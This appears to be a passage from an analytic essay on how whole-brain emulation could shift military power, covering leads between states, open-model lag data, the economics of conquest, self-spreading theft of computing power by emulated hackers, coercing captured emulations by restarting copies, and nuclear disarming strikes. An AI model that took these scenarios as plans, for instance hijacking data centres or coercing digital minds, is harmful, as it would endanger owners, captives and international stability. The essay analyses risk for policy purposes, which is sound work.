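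If the countries start out unequal, the lead is multiplied by the initial ratio of their strengths. If a country half as strong as its rival gets emulations six months earlier, and the doubling time is a year, it would still be only 0.7 times as strong as its rival once both were growing.

The formula also exaggerates the early lead, because emulations would begin as a small part of a large economy. Suppose they do 1 per cent of a country's work at first and double every month while the rest of the economy stays the same size. After six months the leader's output has risen from 100 to 163. If the follower gets emulations at that point, the leader is 1.6 times as large. Six months later the leader is 26 times as large, and the ratio approaches 64 only after that. The most dangerous part of the gap would therefore open after the follower had its own emulations and could work out what was about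 to happen.

Equal growth is a convenient assumption, and it could easily fail. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman imagines emulated researchers working on the emulation software itself. Let s be the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years, h the hardware, and e the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Then

**growth of s = h × e**

and e rises as s rises. If doubling the knowledge always doubles e, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware makes it double ten times as often. If e rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last. A leader with more computers could thus have a shorter doubling time as well as a head start.

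Nobody knows how e would behave. Hanson, whose essay *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) prompted Shulman's, expects developers to cut the cost of an emulation by several orders of magnitude quite easily and then to find further improvements hard. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding how its mind worked. If Hanson is right, the easy gains could matter more than economic growth. A country that cut k by a factor of 1,000 in six months could run 1,000 times as many minds on the same chips, without building any new factories.

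### When months equal generations of weapons

A country might not need a much larger economy if its weapons were far more advanced. Shulman and Armstrong make this argument about an AI arms race. They worry that AI would speed up research so much that a rival a few months behind would be many generations behind in technology. They think a lead that large is much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear rival than a lead of one generation. They don't think AI-controlled drones would upset the balance between major powers, since a state with slightly worse drones could still rely on older weapons, including nuclear ones.

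They compare this with the first nuclear tests. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The Soviet Union and Britain took four and seven years even with inside help. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, and British scientists had worked on it. If a government kept emulations to itself for that long and used them to speed up its research, it could get very far ahead.

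The number of generations is easy to estimate:

**generations ahead = L × a / g**

The first country's lead, measured in generations of weapons, is its head start multiplied by how many times faster research goes, divided by how long a generation used to take. If a generation used to take 15 years, an invented but reasonable figure for aircraft or submarines, then with a hundredfold acceleration a six-month head start is worth 50 years of ordinary research, or more than three generations. With a tenfold acceleration, it is worth a third of a generation. If a fifth of the work is physical and can't be sped up, research can go at most five times faster, and six months is worth at most a sixth of a generation. A four-year head start at five times the ordinary speed would still be worth 1.3 generations.

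A tenfold acceleration could still have dramatic effects at the right moment. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's technology being developed in a decade. About 200 days would then have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and a country seven months ahead would have had a bomb at about the time its rival learned that atoms could be split. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields that run on reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive. A bomb is unlikely to be developed ten times faster, because factories have to produce the uranium or plutonium for it.

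The argument is also about weapon designs, and a country can fight only with weapons it has built. A leader with blueprints three generations ahead and a handful of prototypes would still have to build enough of the new weapons before its rival caught up. Shulman and Armstrong's argument is therefore strongest for weapons that work in small numbers or consist of software, and weakest for weapons an army needs by the thousand.

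### How rivals would catch up

In his essay, Hanson mainly argues that the leader couldn't stay far ahead. He expects a working emulation, even a very expensive one, to draw enormous investment into rival projects. He can't imagine many ways of emulating a brain, so he thinks the rivals would already be on roughly the right track. He finds it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He thinks a leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

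A year is a long lead under Hanson's own growth forecasts. With a doubling time of a month, a country would end up 4,096 times as strong as a rival that started a year later, a far larger lead than Britain ever had. Hanson can reply that the doublings wouldn't start on the first day. He expects months or years to pass while regulators approve emulations and businesses reorganise around them, and competitors would use that time to catch up.

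A government in a hurry could skip the approvals. Shulman argued in a 2008 reply to Hanson that no American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. The state would take over the project, give it a large share of the country's server farms, and scan only people whose loyalty it trusted. He pointed out that armies have kept secrets for long periods when the people involved supported the cause. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets from the Nazis much better. Hanson answered that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so copies of one person might not stay united.

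Shulman's case is the stronger one if the project is military, because a military project doesn't need to sell anything or ask anyone's permission. But the project would be much harder to hide than the method. Thousands of people would work on the buildings, chips and power supply, and running ten thousand minds at about 700 kilowatts each would take seven gigawatts of electricity. Rivals would probably learn quite soon that emulation worked, but not how to do it themselves.

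How much that news helped followers would depend on which technology had come last. If it was hardware, every serious project would already know the method, and a follower could catch up by buying a bigger computer. If it was neuroscience, the leader might be the only one with the missing insight, and followers would learn only that it existed. This second order of events would let the leader run thousands of minds at once, and it may also give the leader the longest head start. The hardware overhang would also help followers with plenty of chips, because they could run thousands of minds on the day they got the method.

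The follower might steal the technology. A mind modelled with simple firing neurons takes up about 8,000 terabytes, so copying one out over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection would take about ten weeks, and a competent guard should notice. The same data would fit on fewer than 300 large hard drives, which a van could carry. A spy might need only the software and the rules for neurons, which would probably be far smaller, because the follower could apply them to brains it had scanned itself. Shulman expects the incentive to pirate emulations to be greater than for any software so far, because their labour would be such a large part of what businesses pay for. Private thieves as well as foreign spies would therefore try to steal the files.

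A stolen emulation would also be useful sooner than stolen bomb plans. Soviet spies could bring home a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium. An emulation would work as soon as the thief loaded it onto enough chips. But a country without the chips would gain little, and American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. If a state with few data centres stole an emulation, L might shrink to almost nothing, yet the United States could still run many times as many emulations.

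### How far behind are rival AI models?

AI is one of the few technologies where we can measure how fast followers catch up. Some developers keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's servers. Others make their models open by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can run them. Several groups have measured how long the best open model takes to match what the best closed model could do earlier.

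In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open AI models lagged closed ones by three months on average. In May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, it found a lag of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag rose to six months when it required the open model to score strictly higher. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap again on 3 December 2026. The best open model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind.

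The lag is longer in hacking, the skill closest to military use. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for open models, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that a British government institute found four to seven months. Open models could still do harm despite the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how one turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks, at about $1,000 each.

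Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of tasks they can complete, and that closed models double that length every 5.5 months. By the lead formula, closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long. But Mozilla finds that open models double faster, every 3.9 months, so they would catch up in about 11 months if both rates held. In Epoch AI's figures, however, the average lag rose from three months to four.

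A lag of three to seven months in developing emulations would make the leader 1.2 to 1.5 times as strong as its followers if strength doubled every year, and 8 to 128 times as strong if it doubled every month. The growth rate therefore affects the size of the lead far more than the exact length of the lag does.

The AI figures probably understate the lead a secret programme could get. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. Followers in AI can also read published papers, hire each other's staff and study the answers leading models give paying customers. A military emulation project would try to deny its rivals all of this. If it succeeded, the four years the Soviet Union needed for its bomb would be a better guide than the three months Moonshot needed. A four-year lead would make the leader 16 times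 as strong as its follower, even with a doubling time of a year.

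## What a victor could seize

Even a state that is sure of winning a war has to consider G, the gain from victory in the inequality p × G > C. G includes the wealth the victor takes and the safety and power that come from no longer having a rival. Writers have argued for more than a century about how much wealth a victor can take, mostly disagreeing about whether a conquered population will work for its conqueror. Emulation might change the answer.

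### Has conquest paid?

In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1910) argued that a nation does not grow richer by taking land from another, because a modern conqueror has to leave property with its owners. Many European politicians and journalists at the time assumed the opposite. When Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France, it also annexed the people who owned the province's wealth, and they kept it. A critic in the Daily Mail had valued the province at $330 million and its yearly revenue at $40 million. Angell replied that the province paid the imperial treasury about $5.6 million a year, the same per head as Prussia, and cost Germany more than that.

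Angell thought outright confiscation would backfire. Europe's banks and companies depended on one another's credit, so if a German army looted London, Berlin would lose more than the army took. As evidence, he compared the prices of government bonds. Belgian 3 per cent bonds sold at 96 and German ones at 82. Norway's 3.5 per cent bonds sold at 102 and Russia's at 81, although Russia had an army of four million and Norway had almost none. Investors evidently did not expect a conqueror to seize Norwegian wealth. But armies are expensive, and the great powers' bonds may have been cheap because their governments spent and borrowed so much.

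Angell also asked whether conquest makes the ordinary citizen richer, but a government at war may not care, because it wants coal, steel and shells. Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, pointed out that Angell's theory covers only industrial nations that depend on foreign trade, joint-stock companies and credit. A state-run emulation programme might depend very little on these once it had its chips, so Angell's argument gives little reason to think it would be safe from conquest.

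Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, studied what occupiers gained in five cases: the German occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the occupation of the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, the Nazi occupation of western Europe, and Soviet rule in eastern Europe. He found that a ruthless invader could suppress resistance and make an industrial society work for it. Conquest paid badly in Belgium and at first in the Ruhr, he argues, because the occupiers were not ruthless enough. By what he considers a conservative estimate, a conquered country is worth half as much to its conqueror as a committed ally.

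Under Nazi occupation, France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. According to *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, the French payments were among the largest international transfers on record, equivalent to cutting the country's consumption by 16 per cent for twenty years.

Liberman deliberately left out the cost of the fighting, sanctions by other countries and the benefit of removing a hostile neighbour, so he measured part of G in the inequality and omitted most of C. He accepts that conquest usually brings no net gain once the fighting and the reactions of rivals are counted. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review in Times Higher Education, calls the book clever but unconvincing for this reason. Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia brought it into war with the far stronger United States,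 and Soviet control of eastern Europe led to NATO and a costly arms race.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, raised two more doubts. Countries that are easy to conquer may also be easy to rule, so we can infer little from France about what would have happened in an occupied Britain. And the Soviet empire, Liberman's only case from after 1945, probably lost money. The think tank RAND estimated that the empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with almost two-thirds of that going to eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked to learn that subsidies to these allies came to $17 billion a year.

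Liberman still seems right that a conqueror who wants weapons quickly and doesn't care what happens to the country afterwards can extract a lot from it. That may be the relevant case for emulation.

### Why skilled people are hard to loot

Brooks thinks a conqueror would get less from a modern economy even if nobody resisted. An overseer can see whether a labourer is digging, but it is much harder to tell whether an engineer is working on a problem. The occupier therefore has to supervise skilled workers closely, which tends to reduce innovation. Investors also stop funding risky new ideas, because nothing prevents an occupier from confiscating the proceeds.

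Some of the best-qualified people will leave before the borders close. The Soviet Union took German scientists back with it after the Second World War, but no conqueror can move a whole skilled workforce, and machines are worth less without the people who know how to run them. Money can leave even faster than people. When Iraqi forces searched the computers of Kuwait City's banks in 1990, they found that the money had already gone abroad electronically.

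Production is also spread over many countries. A conqueror who captures a factory that makes car transmissions still has to find engines and body panels elsewhere, and foreign customers will look for a safer supplier. Companies share research across borders too, so taking one country might yield only part of a technology. In 1992, for example, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba agreed to develop a chip together.

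A rich state can often buy what it would otherwise have to conquer. By 1989, a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations were subsidiaries of American companies. Brooks gives this as a reason the United States has no wish to invade Canada.

He concedes that none of these arguments is decisive alone, and that there have been too few recent conquests of advanced countries to test them. But most of the arguments rest on the fact that people carry their skills in their heads and can leave, slack off or refuse to work.

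### When the workforce is software

In an emulation economy, many of those skills would be in files, and the files would be in buildings. An army could capture both.

A victor who captured five million AI chips could immediately load its own emulations onto them, with no help from the defeated population beyond perhaps a few technicians. It could run captured power stations with as little help, and mines and factories too if its robots were good enough. Angell argued that an invader could not destroy a conquered people without destroying the workforce and the market that made the country worth having. That restraint could disappear, because a victor with emulated workers might need neither.

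The country that leads in emulation would gain less from capturing minds than a follower would. The leader could already make as many copies of its own engineers as its chips could run, so another country's engineers would add only what they knew that its own did not. A few people, such as an officer who plans submarine patrols, would still be very valuable to it. A follower could get the whole technology from one captured mind and the software that runs it.

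A captor would have unusual power over emulated minds. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's warning that emulations could be copied, edited and instantly erased. An interrogator who wanted to know where the submarines are could tell a captured officer a lie and, if it failed, restart the officer from a saved copy and try another. The interrogator could do this a thousand times, learning from each attempt, and the officer would never remember the earlier ones.

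Similar methods would work on engineers. A captor could give a hundred copies of one engineer the same design task under different threats and promises, then use whichever treatment produced the best work. A supervisor who can't tell whether one engineer is thinking or shirking can learn a lot by comparing the copies. This largely answers Brooks's point about hidden effort.

Comparing the copies' work fails if they all shirk in the same way. An engineer sabotaging a missile might hide a small flaw in the guidance software, and the other copies might well think of the same flaw. A careful captor would therefore use captives mainly for work it could check. Members of Shulman's superorganisms would also be hard to threaten with deletion, because they accept it for the good of their group. But the captor could train thousands of copies in different ways and keep the most obedient. It could also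 break their loyalty with the kind of experiments that Shulman expects will make emulations more productive.

Cryptography might protect emulations from a victor who seized them. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) describes how programmers might rewrite a digital person's code so that nobody could rewind, duplicate or torment that person without permission, even with full access to the code. With current cryptography, running the rewritten code would take far more computation. Christiano expects this overhead to fall far enough to make protection practical for some digital people, but probably not to become negligible. If a protected emulation needed a thousand times as much computing power, a state that could run ten thousand unprotected emulations could run only ten protected ones. It would probably protect those who knew its secrets and leave the rest unprotected.

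Emulation weakens Brooks's argument about dispersed production much less. The most advanced chip factories depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, and on parts and chemicals from many others. A victor who captured such a factory could run it only until a part broke or supplies ran out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This would also reduce what an invader could gain by taking any one country.

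### What the loser could destroy

The defender could destroy its emulated minds before the victor seized them. If it kept its saved copies encrypted, it could make them all unreadable by destroying the key. Running minds would be harder to protect because a chip normally has to hold a readable version of whatever it is working on, but cutting the power would erase that version. The victor would therefore need surprise or inside help to capture many minds.

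Chips take longer to destroy than files, but staff could still set fire to the machine halls or blow up the large transformers outside, which can take more than a year to replace. A defender could announce such plans in advance so that an attacker would expect to gain less from victory.

A losing state might not carry out a threat to destroy its computers and emulations. In November 1942 the French navy scuttled its fleet at Toulon as German troops came to seize it. French factories, however, kept working for Germany throughout the occupation, because owners and workers still had to make a living. Emulations would have an even stronger reason to keep the computers working, because they would be running on them. A government that regarded its emulations as citizens would also find it very hard to order their deletion, unless it had saved copies somewhere safe. The threat to destroy everything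 is most believable from a state that has already sent copies of its people abroad.

Most victors would probably capture a damaged economy that still had its land and power stations, but only some of its chips and a few of its minds. If the defender destroyed half of what it had and the victor could use half of the rest, the victor would gain a quarter of the defeated economy.

### Stealing computers without an invasion

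A state might not need to invade to seize processing time. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that emulation is comparatively safe if computer owners can essentially enforce their property rights in processing time, but more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

The reason is that theft could feed itself. A thief who breaks into a suitable data centre could use it to run emulated hackers, and they could break into the next one. This works like an epidemic:

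**R = q × t**

Here q is the number of further hackers that could run on the computing power each hacker steals per month, and t is the number of months before the owner removes the thieves. If R is above 1, the theft spreads. Suppose every two hackers steal enough each month to run one more. If owners remove them after one month, R is 0.5 and the attack dies out. If owners take four months, R is 2 and each round of theft is twice as large as the last.

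With today's chips, emulated hackers would struggle to get R above 1. Even a mind modelled with simple firing neurons would fill the memory of 100,000 H100s, and the world's AI chips could hold only about 150 such minds. To gain one extra hacker, a thief would have to take over an entire data centre drawing nearly 70 megawatts, and its owner would almost certainly notice.

If chips became a thousand times better over 20 years, however, a mind would fit on about a hundred of them, and there would be many more places to hide it. Theft is therefore most dangerous if emulation arrives late, when powerful computers are common. Eckersley and Sandberg would prefer emulation to arrive early, and they tentatively suggest that owners will be able to keep their machines secure.

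Recent experience with AI gives some support to both sides. Epoch AI found that an open model could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each, so a fix can help attackers until users install it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher and contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects AI to dramatically lower the barriers to cyber warfare.

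But defenders can also use AI, and the companies with the best models can search for flaws before anyone else has a model as good. Cerchione's *Honor Among Thieves* describes two projects, Glasswing and Daybreak, that aimed to find and fix vast numbers of flaws, and argues that slowing the spread of hacking skill may be enough. Open models lag four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, so defenders have roughly that long.

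A few months should be enough to repair a data centre with one competent owner, but not to repair millions of neglected home computers. Since emulations would need data centres, the evidence slightly favours Eckersley and Sandberg's safer case. But a lead of a few months protects only whoever has the best models, so if the leading state is the thief, its victims will be several months behind.

Before emulation arrives, AI may also show whether owners can keep control of their computers. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a discussion on a science-fiction forum, one contributor suggested that a highly competent AI could probably hack or enslave an emulation easily. AI systems need far fewer chips than an emulation, so they could start stealing computers on a large scale first. If owners still controlled their computers after years of such attacks, emulated hackers would be a smaller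 worry.

A state could gain part of G by theft while avoiding much of C. The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same collection as Brundage that even a state with massive economic and military advantages from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, though theft doesn't require an invasion. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that covert attacks are hard to deter, and a victim that doesn't know who robbed it can't credibly threaten to retaliate. A state that could steal its rival's computing power would have less reason to send an army, although a victim that did identify the thief might start a war over it. Theft could also help a follower catch up with the leader.

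### Conquest compared with growth

Even a valuable prize may not be worth a war if the state could build the same thing at home. Suppose two economies are the same size and one captures the other undamaged. The victor is now twice as large. It would also have been twice as large after one doubling time of peaceful growth. In general, conquest saves

**T × log₂(1 + v)**

of growth, where T is the doubling time and v is the part of the captured economy that the victor can use, as a fraction of its own economy. The table shows what it would gain by taking a rival of equal size:

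| Doubling time | All of it usable | Half usable | A quarter usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 18 days | 10 days |
| 1 year | 1 year | 7 months | 4 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 10½ months | 6 months |
| 15 years | 15 years | 9 years | 5 years |

The last row is close to the industrial economy Hanson describes, and the first row is close to the emulation economy he expects. A usable share of one half corresponds to Liberman's estimate for a conquered country, and a share of one quarter corresponds to the damaged prize.

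Suppose the war lasts a year and uses up a quarter of what the state would otherwise have invested. Its economy then grows a quarter more slowly, so the state loses three months of growth. If the economy doubles every month, capturing everything intact saves only one month, and the state ends the year with an economy a quarter of the size it would have reached at peace. If the economy doubles every year, conquest saves seven months when half the prize is usable and four when a quarter is, both more than the three lost. With a 15-year doubling time, it saves years. Leaving aside the dead and the risk of retaliation, conquest is therefore a good investment only when growth is slow.

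The argument assumes that the war is slow compared with growth. If emulations and robots fought it in a week, and the economy stood still meanwhile, the state would lose seven days of growth to save ten or eighteen, even if its economy doubled every month. They might be able to destroy an enemy's forces that quickly, but occupying the country, repairing its transformers and restarting its data centres would probably take longer.

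A more serious objection is that a government may fight to remove a rival as well as to gain wealth. Two equal rivals whose economies both double every month are still equal a year later, so waiting brings neither closer to dominance. Liberman's accounts and the table both leave out the benefit of removing an enemy. A government that fears its rival might accept losing three months of growth to eliminate that rival.

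This motive should be weaker for a leader far ahead, because the prize is tiny. A leader with a one-year head start and a doubling time of a month would be 4,096 times as large as its follower. Taking everything the follower owned would save it about fifteen minutes of growth. The follower might still be dangerous, especially with nuclear weapons, but the leader would have no economic reason to attack. The leader has the most to gain when the two are nearly equal, but it is also least sure of winning then.

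### When growth runs out

Growth at this speed can't last long. Ten thousand emulations would use about seven gigawatts. After nine doublings, they would use as much electricity as the whole world generates today. After about 24, they would use as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. That would take 24 years if the economy doubled every year, or two years if it doubled every month. A country with a fiftieth of the Earth's surface would reach the limit of its own sunlight five or six doublings sooner.

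Better chips would postpone the limit, since the brain itself needs only 20 watts, and growth might continue in space. But the faster an economy grows, the sooner it runs out of room to grow, and that room is what makes growth a better choice than war. As growth slows, the state moves down the table, and matching the gains from conquest takes years of growth instead of days. Once growth stops, the state can't gain by waiting what it could gain by seizing a neighbour's land.

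Recent work on AI raises similar concerns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that fast technological progress would bring, so space could also become a cause of conflict. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) predicts that competition for resources would be the main cause of geopolitical instability in futures where people believe AI is conscious, whether or not they are right, though it rates the risk of instability no higher than moderate in any of its four scenarios.

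If land and minerals were the scarce resources, a defender would also find it harder to destroy what an attacker wanted. It could encrypt its emulated minds and burn its data centres, but it couldn't do much to a sunny desert or a copper deposit. The victor wouldn't need the local people either, because it could bring its own workforce on a truckload of chips. Brooks's reasons for thinking that conquest is no longer profitable would then barely apply, since he was writing about economies in which people were worth more than land.

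## Whether the leader could disarm a nuclear rival

None of these prizes is worth taking if the loser can still destroy the winner's cities. A disarming strike would have to stop nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons within minutes. Specialists call a strike that succeeds completely a "splendid first strike".

A rival's nuclear weapons are hard to destroy for different reasons. Missile silos are in fixed, known locations, but only an almost direct hit will destroy one, and its missile can be launched within minutes. Submarines hide in the ocean, and each can carry as many as 200 warheads. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which can leave their garrisons and hide.

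In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence, described three ways to get past these protections. An attacker could find and destroy all the weapons, disable the command system used to launch them, or shoot down the missiles that survive. An attacker would probably combine all three.

### How many warheads could survive

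Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. On average 200 × (1 − p) warheads survive, and the chance that none survives is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that at least one is left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 10% |

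So even a weapon that works 99 times out of 100 would probably leave the attacker facing retaliation. To have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding it, the attacker would need a weapon that fails only about once in 2,000 times.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AI race, gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a first strike:

**V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

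Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the loss from the fighting itself. On an invented scale, victory is worth 100, D is 1,000 and I is 5. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each warhead, π is 13 per cent, and victory would have to be worth 6,500 for the strike to be worthwhile. With victory worth 100, the strike is worthwhile only if π is above 91 per cent.

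The formula treats one surviving warhead as being as bad as 200, and strategists disagree about whether that is right. Most academics think it nearly is, according to Winter-Levy, because even a tenth of Russia's arsenal would devastate the United States. The American government has long planned on the opposite view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If p is 99 per cent, there is a 98 per cent chance that no more than five of the 200 warheads survive. It is hard to imagine a government accepting that risk over another country's data centres, though it might well do so if it thought nuclear war was about to start anyway.

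The calculation also assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', but all the warheads on a submarine sink together. If the 200 were spread evenly over ten submarines and the attacker had a 99 per cent chance of sinking each one, two warheads would still survive on average, but the chance that none survived would rise from 13 to 90 per cent. In most of the remaining cases, one submarine would survive and the attacker would face its 20 warheads.

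An attack on the command links is the extreme case. If it has a 90 per cent chance of silencing the whole arsenal, the attacker has the same chance of escaping retaliation, without needing 99.95 per cent reliability against each warhead. If it fails, all 200 warheads may be launched.

Shared failures can hurt the attacker too. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy can fool the attacker's submarine detectors, the strike has at most a 90 per cent chance of success, however good the missiles are. Emulated engineers could make each missile more reliable, but they couldn't remove this kind of doubt without a test against the real enemy, which would look like the start of a war.

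### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with each other. But between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean.

A leader could assign a copy of its best sonar analyst to every underwater microphone it owned, but AI can probably do this job more cheaply. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only slightly. He sees no serious threat to today's well-hidden submarines in the near term. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that a navy can use the same sensors and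 underwater drones to protect its submarines from hunters.

These findings are reassuring about AI in the next decade or two, but Schons doesn't expect a human emulation before the late 2040s. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) looked as far ahead as the 2050s and, according to its subtitle, the task of keeping missile submarines hidden "may be insuperable". The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to serve for decades. Before the last of them first went on patrol, the tenfold speed-up that Pruet and colleagues imagine would put undersea sensing fifty years beyond the level the navy had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's life.

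Emulations would therefore matter more as physicists than as sonar analysts. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) makes the most detailed case that a disarming strike could become possible, and lists some ways of finding and tracking submarines that emulations could work on. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Laser satellites might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines that the satellites found.

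A submarine could avoid both kinds of satellite for a while by staying still under cloud. Its navy could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in guarded waters near home. James Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the great powers could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies can't follow.

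A leader that had somehow emulated an enemy admiral might hope to predict where the admiral would send submarines. The admiral could prevent this by choosing the submarines' routes at random.

### Finding missile trucks

An attacker that spots a missile truck has to hit it before it drives away. If the truck moves at speed v and a warhead arrives t hours after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere in an area of

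**π × (v × t)²**

where π is now the ordinary 3.14. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck that nobody has seen for 20 minutes could be anywhere in 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead wrecks every truck within three kilometres, the attacker needs about 45 warheads to be sure of that truck. With a delay of ten minutes it needs about 11, and with two minutes only one. Trucks mostly keep to roads, so the real numbers would be lower.

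Emulated analysts could shorten the delay. An analyst running at a hundred times human speed would need six seconds to interpret a photograph that takes a person ten minutes. But emulated analysts couldn't make a satellite pass overhead sooner or a missile fly faster. According to a research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation, pessimists have underrated gaps in satellite coverage, because gaps of tens of minutes let a truck move tens of kilometres unseen. Even with no gaps, a missile fired from a submarine 2,000 kilometres away takes about ten minutes to arrive. An attacker who couldn't redirect the missile in flight would still need about 11 warheads for each truck.

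The defender has cheap countermeasures that don't require emulations or even good computers. Trucks that drive twice as fast have four times the area to hide in. Nine convincing decoys for every real truck multiply the attacker's targets by ten, and netting over the roads can hide both the trucks and the decoys.

But the trucks are hard to find only when they are on the road. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, that Russia and China keep theirs in garrisons in peacetime. An attack without warning would catch most of the arsenal in places the attacker already knew, leaving only a few submarines to find. Surprise would therefore help the leader more than almost any new sensor. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* finds that China still relies heavily on its trucks and that its forces are much less likely to survive than policymakers might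 expect.

### Shooting down the missiles that are left

If a first strike destroys 99 per cent of the warheads and missile defences stop 95 per cent of the rest, only 0.05 per cent get through, which gives the attacker the 99.95 per cent success rate it sought. Each system could be much less reliable than a first strike alone would have to be, which is why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the plan workable.

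The United States currently has 44 interceptors that can hit long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. Firing four at each warhead would stop about 96 per cent of them, so the whole stock could engage eleven warheads. A single submarine that the attacker had missed could launch 200 warheads, which would require 800 interceptors. The 96 per cent figure also assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fools one will probably fool the next three.

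Better defences are extremely expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by doing the thinking that goes into it. Two American rocket companies spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research, 21 or 22 per cent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching the rockets.

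If research and administration became free, a rocket would still cost a third to a half of what it does now. A tenfold cut would require savings on nearly everything else, including parts from other companies. Pimpale expects those parts to get cheaper too, since much of the price of a specialised part covers design and testing. But in his own example, an interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while a missile still costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would make one interceptor as expensive as one missile, and the defender would need several interceptors per warhead even without decoys.

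Emulations would do less than AI to make interceptors cheap. An emulation that used 700 kilowatts would cost about $600,000 a year in electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting its chips. It might invent a better interceptor, but it would be expensive to use for the paperwork on the roughly 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale would like to put in orbit.

The rival could also make its warheads harder to stop. Russia and China equip their missiles with decoys, though CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* questions whether Iran and North Korea could easily do the same. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean. A desperate state could smuggle bombs into the leader's cities in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia.

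### Breaking the command system

Hacking might be the first way to disarm a rival, since it doesn't have to wait for factories. An attacker might blind the rival's early-warning radars, delay its orders or send its forces false ones. Even a short delay could let the attacker destroy missiles in their silos while the rival's leaders were still trying to reach their officers.

The hackers would face a complicated target. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, with backups that use different software and frequencies, and some countries bury their command bunkers 700 metres underground. The hackers would also need undetected access for a long time, and they could practise only on a model of the network, whose accuracy would be limited by how much they knew about a very secret system.

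Emulation might help with this last problem in a way that AI can't. If the attacker captured or secretly scanned one of the rival's launch officers, the emulation would know the procedures, the exercises and which colleagues cut corners. It could play the defender in thousands of rehearsals. The rival could change its codes and procedures as soon as an officer went missing, but its officers' habits and personalities would be harder to change.

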